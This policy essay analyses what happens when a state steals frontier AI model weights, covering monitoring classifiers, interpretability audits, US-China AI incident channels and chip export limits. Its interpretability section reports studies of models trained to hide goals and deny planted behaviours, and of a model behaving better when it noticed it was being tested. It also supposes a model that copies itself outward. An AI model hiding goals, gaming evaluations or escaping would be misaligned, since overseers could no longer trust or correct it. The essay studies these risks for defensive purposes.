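Some of the thief's own hackers might also keep using the service. A state that wanted to keep the theft secret would probably limit the stolen copy to a few trusted units, and it might not have enough chips to run the model for everyone else. The two undergraduates would be unlikely to get access. Monitoring could therefore still catch some people working for the thief, though probably not those on its most important operations.

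Criminals are the largest group that monitoring still covers, and they do a lot of damage. Anthropic's 2026 cases include several clusters of hackers it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One cluster took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and another got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In a third case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing over 2,100 sets of cloud login credentials from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. These groups used Anthropic's weaker models. The classifiers on Fable 5 are meant to keep a much stronger hacking model from them, and they still serve that purpose if a state holds a secret copy.

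The evidence that the classifiers can do this is fairly good. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to bypass them for rewards, and none found a method that worked universally. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent such methods forever, but it wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them before they do much harm.

Monitoring also protects customers, including from the thief. If someone takes over a company's account and uses the model against that company, the developer can notice. Anthropic has caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. After the release, the classifiers and logs would also help protect customers' agents from prompt injections that the thief had prepared on its own copy, unless it had stolen the classifiers too.

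The protection against criminals ends if the stolen weights leak to them. It also ends for any subject a classifier blocks once someone publishes an open-weight model that is equally capable in that subject. Once anyone can download a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5, blocking hacking requests on Fable 5 prevents little harm. The biology classifiers could stay useful for longer if the open-weight model knows little virology. A developer should therefore review its classifiers one subject at a time, rather than switch them all off when one stops being useful.

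After a public leak, monitoring would still cover whatever newer models can do that the leaked one can't. A leaked model could fall behind quickly, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only twelve weeks after Fable 5. In some areas, though, a criminal with the older weights might miss very little, because the 5.1 models matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal hacking tests.

Classifiers that detect distillation help delay the release of an equally capable open-weight model. Anthropic counted seven Chinese labs that had tried to distil its models since February 2026. CyberScoop reports that the largest operation, by people affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Distilled models probably don't keep the original's safeguards, and Anthropic warns that publishing them would spread the abilities beyond any one government's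 control. Stopping distillation keeps those abilities on monitored servers for longer, unless the state that stole the weights distils its copy and one of its companies publishes the result.

### How closing the service encourages theft

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that closing legitimate routes makes theft relatively more attractive. Strict monitoring can have this effect, pushing a state towards stealing the weights even if breaking in is no easier than before.

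Suppose that unrestricted use of a model is worth 100 to a state, and that the state will steal the weights only if theft adds more than 50, given the expense, the risk of exposure and the chance of failure. If the state can get 70 from loosely monitored accounts, theft adds only 30, so it doesn't break in. If the developer then tightens its monitoring and cuts the 70 to 20, theft adds 80. The state breaks in, and the value it gets from the model rises from 70 to 100. If the developer had also made a break-in difficult or risky enough to raise the threshold above 80, the state would have kept using its accounts and got only 20.

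The numbers are invented, and the real effect is probably smaller. A state has alternatives to theft, including other companies' services and open-weight models. For its most sensitive work, it may not want to use an American company's servers at all, and Anthropic's threat reports show why. If so, it would want its own copy however loose the monitoring was. The effect is probably strongest for work that is useful but not very secret, such as the large-scale distillation that Chinese companies have been doing, though a company looking for training data can't easily carry out a break-in on the scale that a state can.

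Before release, the state can't use the model through an account, so it has to choose between stealing the model now and waiting. Waiting is less attractive if the state expects strict classifiers. A state that wanted Fable 5 for hacking, for example, could expect little more from the public version than Opus 4.8 already gave it. The prospect of monitoring can therefore encourage theft before release.

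This is an argument for improving security along with monitoring. It isn't a good argument for letting states use the service freely, because the developer would give away much of what it wants to protect and criminals would benefit too. Anthropic's public documents suggest that its monitoring has moved ahead of its security. In 2025 the company designed its classifiers mainly to stop people with basic scientific training from making weapons, and its weight security to stop attackers other than states. By June 2026 it had widened the biology classifiers, partly because it was worried about "well-resourced malicious actors". Two months later, its weight security still wasn't designed to stop states with novel chains of zero-days. States are only some of the well-resourced attackers, but they could respond to the wider classifiers by trying to steal the weights.

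Criminals are less likely than states to avoid monitoring by stealing the weights. Most criminals couldn't steal them, and developers' present security is meant to stop the few who might. A developer that can afford only one further improvement to its monitoring should consider whom that improvement would affect. Better detection of extortion gangs is worth paying for even with the present security. Stricter checks that mainly hinder foreign intelligence services may achieve little until the weights are much harder to steal.

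A developer that suspects a theft will want defenders to have the model quickly, so it should also check what its classifiers withhold from them. Fable 5 at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with some harmless ones about computer security. Anthropic has already loosened some of these restrictions, and Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for flaws in source code but still blocks riskier hacking work. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. It gives them much of the stronger model's defensive value without direct access to the model. A developer worried about a theft could offer a similar product to hospitals and small suppliers.

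## Does interpretability help the developer or the thief?

Deployment monitoring covers only what a model reads and writes. Interpretability researchers study the calculations in between, partly to find out whether a model is hiding goals. A developer needs to know that about its own model even if a state has copied the weights.

A theft affects interpretability tools and published interpretability knowledge differently. A developer that runs the tools on its own model protects itself and its customers but does nothing about the thief's copy, so Braun's argument also covers monitoring based on interpretability. Anyone who holds weights can use the published methods, and a thief might use them to make its copy safer or to make it a better weapon.

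### Looking inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The software calculates them afresh for every input, so they aren't stored in the weights. A researcher can, for example, train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations for honest answers from those for dishonest ones. Probes take little compute, but each one detects only what somebody thought to look for.

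A sparse autoencoder is a more open-ended tool, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly to work out what the feature represents.

A thief with the weights can calculate the model's activations, which customers can't see. The developer's interpretability tools would also fit the stolen copy exactly, at least until the thief retrained it. They would usually be no use on a different model, which arranges its internal numbers differently. A thief that took only the weights would have to build its own tools. Probes wouldn't take long, but sparse autoencoders can require a lot of computing. Training the large set that Google DeepMind published in 2024 for its small Gemma 2 models took about 15% as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter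 model.

Developers use interpretability tools as one part of a wider audit. In its February risk report, Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, couldn't have undermined the tests of its alignment. The evidence included interpretability work, tests of the model's ability to sabotage, and exercises with deliberately flawed models. The company rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". A state that stole the model could read the published conclusions but would have to repeat the work to check a copy it had altered.

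### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether an audit could find a goal that a model was hiding. They trained a model on documents about invented flaws in the system that scores its answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others it had only read about. It seemed to have learned a general goal of pleasing the scoring system, and further training taught it not to admit this.

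Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found its hidden goal, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the test used a single model with a planted goal, and a goal that arose by accident might look quite different. It is also hard to tell how much interpretability contributed, because those three teams had the training data as well as the weights. A thief with only the weights would have more to work with than the fourth team and less than the other three.

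*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models using different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need no access to the model's internals, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Some tools worked well when researchers tested them separately but didn't improve the agent's results.

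The audits' success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on artificial documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attempts to expose the behaviour, made the audits even harder.

A model's written reasoning can be the best clue to a planted bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditing agent tried to identify each bias and could request interpretability readings, each of which used up two of its turns. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. The more often a model openly used the bias in its reasoning, the more often the agent found it without interpretability readings (correlation 0.79).

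So an auditor should probably start with prompts and written reasoning, and use interpretability for what the model doesn't write down, such as whether it has noticed that it is being tested. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found internal features linked to recognising that a scenario was staged. Suppressing some of these features made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on noticing the test, and the ordinary results were somewhat too favourable. A developer can correct for this only as far as it has found the relevant features, and it may have missed some.

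### What publication gives a thief

Interpretability research has also helped people who want to misuse models. Arditi and colleagues found where open-weight models represent refusal and showed that this knowledge could be used to weaken it. A state gains little from this, since it can easily remove refusals by other means.

A state might gain more from published auditing methods, because it would want to know whether its copy contained a trap, such as a hidden response to theft that the developer had trained in. Methods that find hidden goals could help the state find that too. One of the behaviours in *AuditBench* is a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is close to what a state would fear in a rival's model. *AuditBench*'s models, agent and testing software are public, so a state could practise on them before auditing the stolen model.

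The same research gives a state reason to doubt an audit that finds nothing. If the people who built a test can miss a well-hidden behaviour, a state can't be sure that its stolen copy has none. A developer that wants to deter thieves benefits from this doubt even if it has planted nothing.

An audit can also make a stolen model more useful to the state that took it. If that state understood why Mythos 5 picked the wrong target in the UK institute's hacking tests, it could train the model to avoid such mistakes. This would spare some bystanders, but it would also give the state a more accurate hacking tool. Publishing the audit method makes both outcomes more likely.

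### Would a state audit its stolen model?

A model with dangerous goals threatens whoever runs it. Anthropic describes sabotage as a risk for any powerful organisation that relies heavily on AI, and one of the eight routes to catastrophe it examines is a model that sabotages decisions inside a major government. The company considers serious harm highly plausible if models do important technical work with very little human oversight. It says the likelihood would then depend on whether the models have dangerous goals and how closely people watch them. A state might well give a stolen model important technical work with very little oversight, because secrecy would limit how many people could check the results. The state also couldn't ask the developer for help when something went wrong.

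A state has several reasons to skip the audit anyway:

- **Haste.** The stolen model is worth most before the developer releases it or the state's own laboratories catch up. If that takes six months, a two-month audit uses up a third of the advantage.
- **Cost.** Auditing takes chips and specialists that the state could use for hacking or AI research. Few of the specialists may have clearance to know about the theft.
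- **Missing documentation.** The state may not have the training data, the developer's tools or the list of flaws its staff already know about.
- **Distrust.** Safety material from a rival could itself be a trick.

Distrust is probably the weakest of these obstacles for published methods, because the state can plant a flaw in its own model and check whether the method finds it. Ignorance of the field isn't much of an obstacle either, at least for China, which since 2017 has supplied American AI safety researchers with more co-authors than any other foreign country. Missing documentation is more serious, since all three successful teams in the 2025 audit had the training data.

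A state that stole the weights would most likely audit the model only partially. It would look for disloyalty and sabotage, since these threaten its own operations. It has much less reason to check whether the model would be reckless towards other people, and may find some of that recklessness useful.

### What rivals can share

A developer's government might want a thief to audit its stolen copy properly, since a model that escaped human control could harm everyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers how much a country risks by working with a rival on AI safety. It gives a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides gained from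 avoiding accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

The researchers assessed four areas of AI safety: verification (checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (including shared computers and software), and evaluations. For each, they judged whether cooperation could advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

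| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

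Protocols are the easiest area for rivals to cooperate on because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Rivals can also limit verification to facts they have agreed to reveal, although inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool so that it could cheat later. Developing the tool in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would make that harder. Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability often includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Shared infrastructure is useful for many things besides safety, and a collaborator could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation on evaluations and infrastructure is harder, not that rivals should avoid it.

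Interpretability isn't one of the four areas, but the same questions suggest where it would fall. A general procedure for auditing a model resembles a protocol, particularly if researchers have already published it. A detailed map of what the features in one frontier model represent is closer to an evaluation, because it could also show a rival how to get more out of the model. Sharing all the company's tools would be riskier still, because they would also help with the next model.

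A theft reduces some of these risks, because a thief that already has the weights learns less from a warning about that model. If no theft has happened, the warning gives a rival information about a model it doesn't have.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights without revealing their own security measures. Such standards could benefit the developer's country even if they help a thief guard stolen weights, because a further leak would hurt both countries and both governments would want to keep the model away from criminals.

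### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a possible route for such warnings after a summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. The two governments' short statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

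The statements leave out most of what would make the channel useful. Nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's one-page account gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

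On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing practices could be fairly easy if that means general procedures, but much harder if it means the tests themselves. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits how a state uses a model but doesn't help it find out whether the model has hidden goals.

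A common definition of an "AI incident" would be a sensible next step. Bucknall and colleagues suggested one in 2025, along with rules on who should receive what information. They classed this work under protocols, the area they judged least risky.

Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, which would make a stolen model awkward to report. If a stolen copy started acting against orders, the state holding it would have to admit the theft, pass the copy off as its own model or keep quiet. The state would be tempted to keep quiet if it thought it could contain the problem, but the developer's knowledge of the model may be most useful in those early hours.

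The developer's side could send a warning more easily, because it wouldn't have to accuse anyone. The US government could tell China that a certain kind of training had produced a dangerous hidden goal and explain how to test for it. China could then run the test on a stolen copy or on its own models. Neither government has published anything showing that the channel is meant for this.

### Which flaws to share, and which tools to fund

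Whether a developer should share a flaw in its model depends on whom the flaw endangers. Suppose an audit finds that an unreleased model sometimes tries to copy itself to outside computers. A thief running the same weights faces the same danger, and an escape could hurt people everywhere, so there is a strong case for telling other governments how to detect this behavior. If the flaw only makes the model bad at hiding from security teams, the developer should keep it secret from the thief, who could fix it to make attacks harder to detect. The developer could still tell defenders, who might use the flaw to spot the stolen copy.

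Many flaws, such as a tendency to attack the wrong target, will be harder to classify. The developer would have to estimate whether fixing the flaw does more good than harm, which it can't do well without knowing what the thief is doing. A reasonable rule would be to share flaws that could lead to a loss of human control, and to fix the rest without publicizing them before release.

A confidential warning between governments could come well before the system card and wouldn't have to name the model, though the recipient might guess.

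Because frontier weights might be stolen early, funders should move some interpretability money towards methods that need few resources and work on many models. A thief in a hurry might spend a week on an audit if a tested procedure already exists, but it probably won't spend a year developing one. Small probes that outsiders can rebuild and audits that combine prompts with a few readings of the model's internals are both promising. The developer can use these methods too, so the money isn't wasted if no theft occurs.

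The possibility of theft doesn't strengthen the case for interpretability tools that depend on one company's training data, software and large computing budget. They are still worth funding if they find problems in the developer's own copies of the model, which may be doing much of the company's research. But a plan to protect the world from a particular model shouldn't assume that anyone will run these tools on a stolen copy.

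Developers could also make their models easier to audit. If a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing, anyone who runs the weights can read that reasoning without special tools. Because this is a property of the model, a thief gets it with the weights. The thief could still lose it through careless further training, especially training that rewards reasoning for looking good to a grader.

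## How far can compute limits restrain the thief?

A shortage of chips restrains a careless thief as much as a careful one, whereas an audit makes a stolen model safer only if the thief chooses to carry one out. Since 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips, partly to stop Chinese developers from training frontier models. A thief already has a trained model, so the controls help after a theft only if they limit how much the thief can run it.

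### What the thief still has to pay for

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a thief skips that stage. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's Sella Nevo cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He said running a large model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which he called negligible. That cost is negligible for a single answer, but it adds up for an operation with 100,000 agents generating tokens day and night.

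A simple calculation gives the scale. For each token, the chips multiply each weight in use by a number and add the result to a running total. As Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains, that makes two operations per weight. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.) Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only these "active" weights, or parameters, count:

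tokens per second = (chip's rated operations per second × share of that rate achieved) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Suppose the stolen model has 500 billion active parameters, so each token takes 10^12 operations. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second that achieves 10% of its rating performs 10^14 operations a second. That is enough for 100 tokens a second, or two agents each writing 50 tokens a second.

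| Chips | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 200,000 |

The 10% is a rough allowance for two kinds of inefficiency. Chips sit idle much of the time while weights load from memory, especially when few users share the model. They also process the text an agent reads, and agents read far more than they write. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests how many agents a system can serve. Requests in its coding tasks averaged about 27,000 tokens of input, while outputs were often only a few hundred.

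Long inputs can greatly reduce the number of agents. Epoch AI estimated that about 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short inputs but only 500 million with very long ones. A system that saves and reuses its earlier processing avoids much of this loss. The real number of agents could therefore be several times higher or lower than in the table. A thief could also run more agents by accepting slower ones. At 20 tokens a second, the lowest speed in Artificial Analysis' test, each chip in the example would support five agents.

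The thief needs at least enough chips to hold the model in memory. A model with 500 billion active parameters might have three trillion in total, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need 11 of them to hold the weights and a few more for the text being processed.

### One dangerous question

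Suppose somebody wants help with a weapon and the model has to write 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, to work out the answer. That is about 17 minutes of one chip's output. In practice, the model would run on a group of perhaps 16 chips, which would write the answer at 50 tokens a second and finish in about half an hour.

No export control will keep a capable state from getting 16 chips. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's working assumption for the 950DT, they would cost $320,000, much less than the state probably spent on the theft. Limits on computing power therefore do almost nothing to stop the thief from occasionally asking the model questions with very dangerous answers. They matter only when the thief wants to run the model on a large scale.

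### How many chips China has

Epoch AI compares chips in "H100-equivalents", which its *AI Chip Owners* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second, twice as many as the chip in the example, so it would run about four agents. The 950DT almost exactly matches the chip in the example.

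Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that, excluding smuggled chips, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will be equivalent to about 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it, and Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies. If it had to use only Chinese memory, its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's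 through 2028.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the handicap of a thief that only wants to run a model. How fast a model writes text depends heavily on how fast the chip reads its memory, and Huawei's 950DT reads memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300 at perhaps half the price. Huawei also designed a version of the chip for processing input. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their rated performance. Epoch expects only about 320,000 of the 950DTs this year.

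Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its total. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Isabel Juniewicz, who made the estimate, used two methods. She added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, then adjusted for undetected cases. Separately, she multiplied the number of dealers inside China by how much each seemed to sell. The results were 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly good agreement given how little anyone knows about the share of smuggling that goes undetected.

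Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### What that many chips can do

If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, the country had about two million at the end of 2025. The table applies the example's assumptions to that stock. It uses invented numbers of agents and treats one agent as enough to carry out each network attack.

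| Use of the stolen model | H100-equivalents needed | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 network attacks at once | 250 | 0.01% |
| 200,000 agents doing AI research | 50,000 | 2.5% |
| 10 million agents working across the economy | 2.5 million | 125% |

Chip limits would hardly slow the thief's hacking. If each attack took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median in the UK institute's test, 250 H100s could finish more than 1,500 attacks a day. The Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 had about thirty targets. A thief would probably run out of useful targets, or of staff to read what it had stolen, well before it ran out of chips. Compute would start to limit the thief if it wanted to attack hundreds of thousands of organisations at once.

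A state could also use the stolen model for AI research. China could find 50,000 H100-equivalents if its government made this a priority, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000. But AI researchers, human or artificial, also need chips for their experiments, so the more chips the state gives to its agents, the fewer remain for testing their ideas. Chinese companies would also compete for the same chips to train and serve their own models.

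After a theft, the developer can still use the same model on far more hardware than the thief. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Banerjee imagines a stolen internal model that makes AI research five times faster and lets a lagging country leap ahead. With fewer chips for agents and experiments, that country would probably get a smaller speed-up than the developer, so a chip shortage can preserve part of the developer's lead.

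Compute limits restrict economic use the most. Even if China used every chip it had at the end of 2025, it couldn't run ten million of these agents. A state with fewer chips would reach its limit sooner. Banerjee doubts that Russia, for example, could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines China stealing the weights of an American company's unreleased model in early 2027. In the scenario, China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and makes chips about three years behind the best. The theft speeds up Chinese research, but China still has less computing power than its rival.

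The scenario's description of China's chips has held up well. Epoch estimates China's share of computing power since 2022 at about 10%, and the lag of Huawei's chips at three to four years. At the time, some people thought the forecast underestimated China. In comments on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one reader complained that the forecast practically ignored Chinese chip production. A defender of the forecast replied that CloudMatrix, a Huawei system that links 384 chips to make up for the weakness of each, was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. The defender thought China had a serious chance of overtaking after 2030. The theft is still fictional, and the scenario's date for it is two months away.

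### Longer reasoning and larger teams

Nevo and the philosopher Toby Ord appear to disagree about how much chips matter to a thief. Nevo called the cost of running a model negligible, while Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that it could become the largest cost. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model generate much more text before it answers. If most progress came that way, a thief would avoid the training cost but still have to pay for the reasoning, which would make stealing the weights less attractive.

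In Ord's example, a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, so the chips running the 200,000 agents in the first table would get through only as much work as 2,000 agents did before. Large teams of agents have a similar effect. If each job takes 50 agents, 200,000 agents can do only 4,000 jobs at a time.

This strengthens chip limits against mass use, but Ord notes that it may make rare queries more dangerous. A thief that cares about only a few tasks can use an enormous amount of computing on each, and Ord mentions 100,000 times the usual amount as a possibility. The weapons query above would then take ten billion tokens, which would occupy a thousand of the example's chips for a little over a day. A state could easily spare them. It might then get answers that the model couldn't give in ordinary use, although with current methods more reasoning often stops helping at some point.

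Heavy reasoning could also make export controls easier to evade. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but Ord points out that a state can spread inference across many smaller sites. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time. A batch of 300 H100s is of little use for training a frontier model, but it could run about 1,200 of the example's agents.

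Demand for chips is growing quickly even without a theft. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for AI-generated text at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce it slightly more than triples. If China faces a similar shortage, running a stolen model would use chips that ministries or companies badly want for other work.

### Cheaper inference and smaller models

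Running a model ("inference") also keeps getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A thief wouldn't get all of that saving, because much of it comes from replacing a large model with a better small one, and the stolen model stays the same size.

The thief can still use two publicly known methods to run its copy more efficiently. It can store the weights at lower precision, so that they take up less memory. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when the input is fairly short.

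Distillation could save much more compute. If the state used the stolen model to train another with a tenth as many active parameters, a thousand chips could run about 20,000 agents instead of 2,000. The smaller model would probably be worse at difficult work, but the state could use it for routine tasks and keep the original for the rest.

Better hardware also makes it possible to run more agents, mainly for those who can buy it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that global capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power. This measure of capacity includes memory and the links between chips, which have improved quickly. Most of the newest chips go to American companies, so China's capacity has probably grown more slowly. The gap may have widened even though both sides can now run more agents.

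Some harmful uses need so little computing that chip limits can't affect them. Prateek Puri of RAND studied disinformation, phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or sending money), voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes in *Small models, big threats* (2026). The paper breaks each campaign into steps, such as writing posts or generating images, and measures the computing each step takes with models of under 30 billion parameters. A single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle nearly all the campaigns. Ten V100s, old Nvidia chips that anyone can buy second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would exceed the upper estimate of the computing needed for every campaign.

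Puri also found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein shapes or transcribing customer calls, took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate business and research. He didn't show that such small models are good enough for every campaign to succeed, but they are improving quickly. The model size needed for a given score on a set of standard tests fell about tenfold in a year, although some developers may have tuned their models to those tests.

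These campaigns don't require stolen weights, since suitable models are already free to download. Puri's results matter more later, if somebody distils a stolen frontier model into one that runs on a desktop computer and the small version leaks. Chip limits will then no longer restrain its users. Chip limits therefore work best in the first months after a theft, when the model is expensive to run and few others have anything like it. That period may be short for hacking, where Epoch AI finds open-weight models only six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

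### Export controls in late 2026

Until November 2026, Nvidia sold China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, under an arrangement between its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

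On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on sales to data centres abroad. It restricts sales connected with more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's purpose as making it harder for companies from those countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI is the administration's term for AI.)

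The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, even though the US government had approved the sales. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. One quarter's approved sales may therefore have given China about as much computing power as the Horinger data centre.

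Selling China more chips would have made a big difference. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. By the example's arithmetic, those chips would run about 12 million agents, whereas China's end-2025 stock couldn't support ten million.

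Export controls don't affect chips already in China. A state that stole a model today would run it on chips it already owned, and the November changes would mostly affect what it could do a year or two from now. If the model is valuable mainly in its first six months, export controls, like better security, have to be in place before the theft.

The rule on foreign data centres would affect a thief only indirectly. A state that wanted to keep a theft secret would avoid putting the weights on someone else's computers in Malaysia. But it could move ordinary Chinese customers to rented chips abroad and use the domestic chips this freed up for the stolen model. As of April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally.

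Controls on memory may limit a thief more than controls on finished chips. Memory currently limits Huawei's production, and a model needs to read memory quickly to generate text. Chinese factories are catching up, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Smuggled memory would also help Huawei, but even ten times its domestic supply in 2028 would bring its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

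Chip limits also give a state a reason to steal. A country with too few chips to train its own frontier model can still run a stolen one, so the export controls that limit what China could do with stolen weights also make those weights more valuable to it. A state with plenty of chips would be a stronger competitor with or without a theft, so this incentive doesn't make the controls a mistake. But a government that relies on them has more reason to worry about weight security.

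### Checks built into the chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to make smuggling harder by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting data centres, having companies vouch for their chips, and having the chips respond to location signals.

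Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that nobody can copy to another device. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could travel further and back in that time. The chip could delay its reply to seem further away, but it could not seem closer than it is. A chip registered in Malaysia but moved to Beijing would need at least 29 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 4,300 kilometres away.

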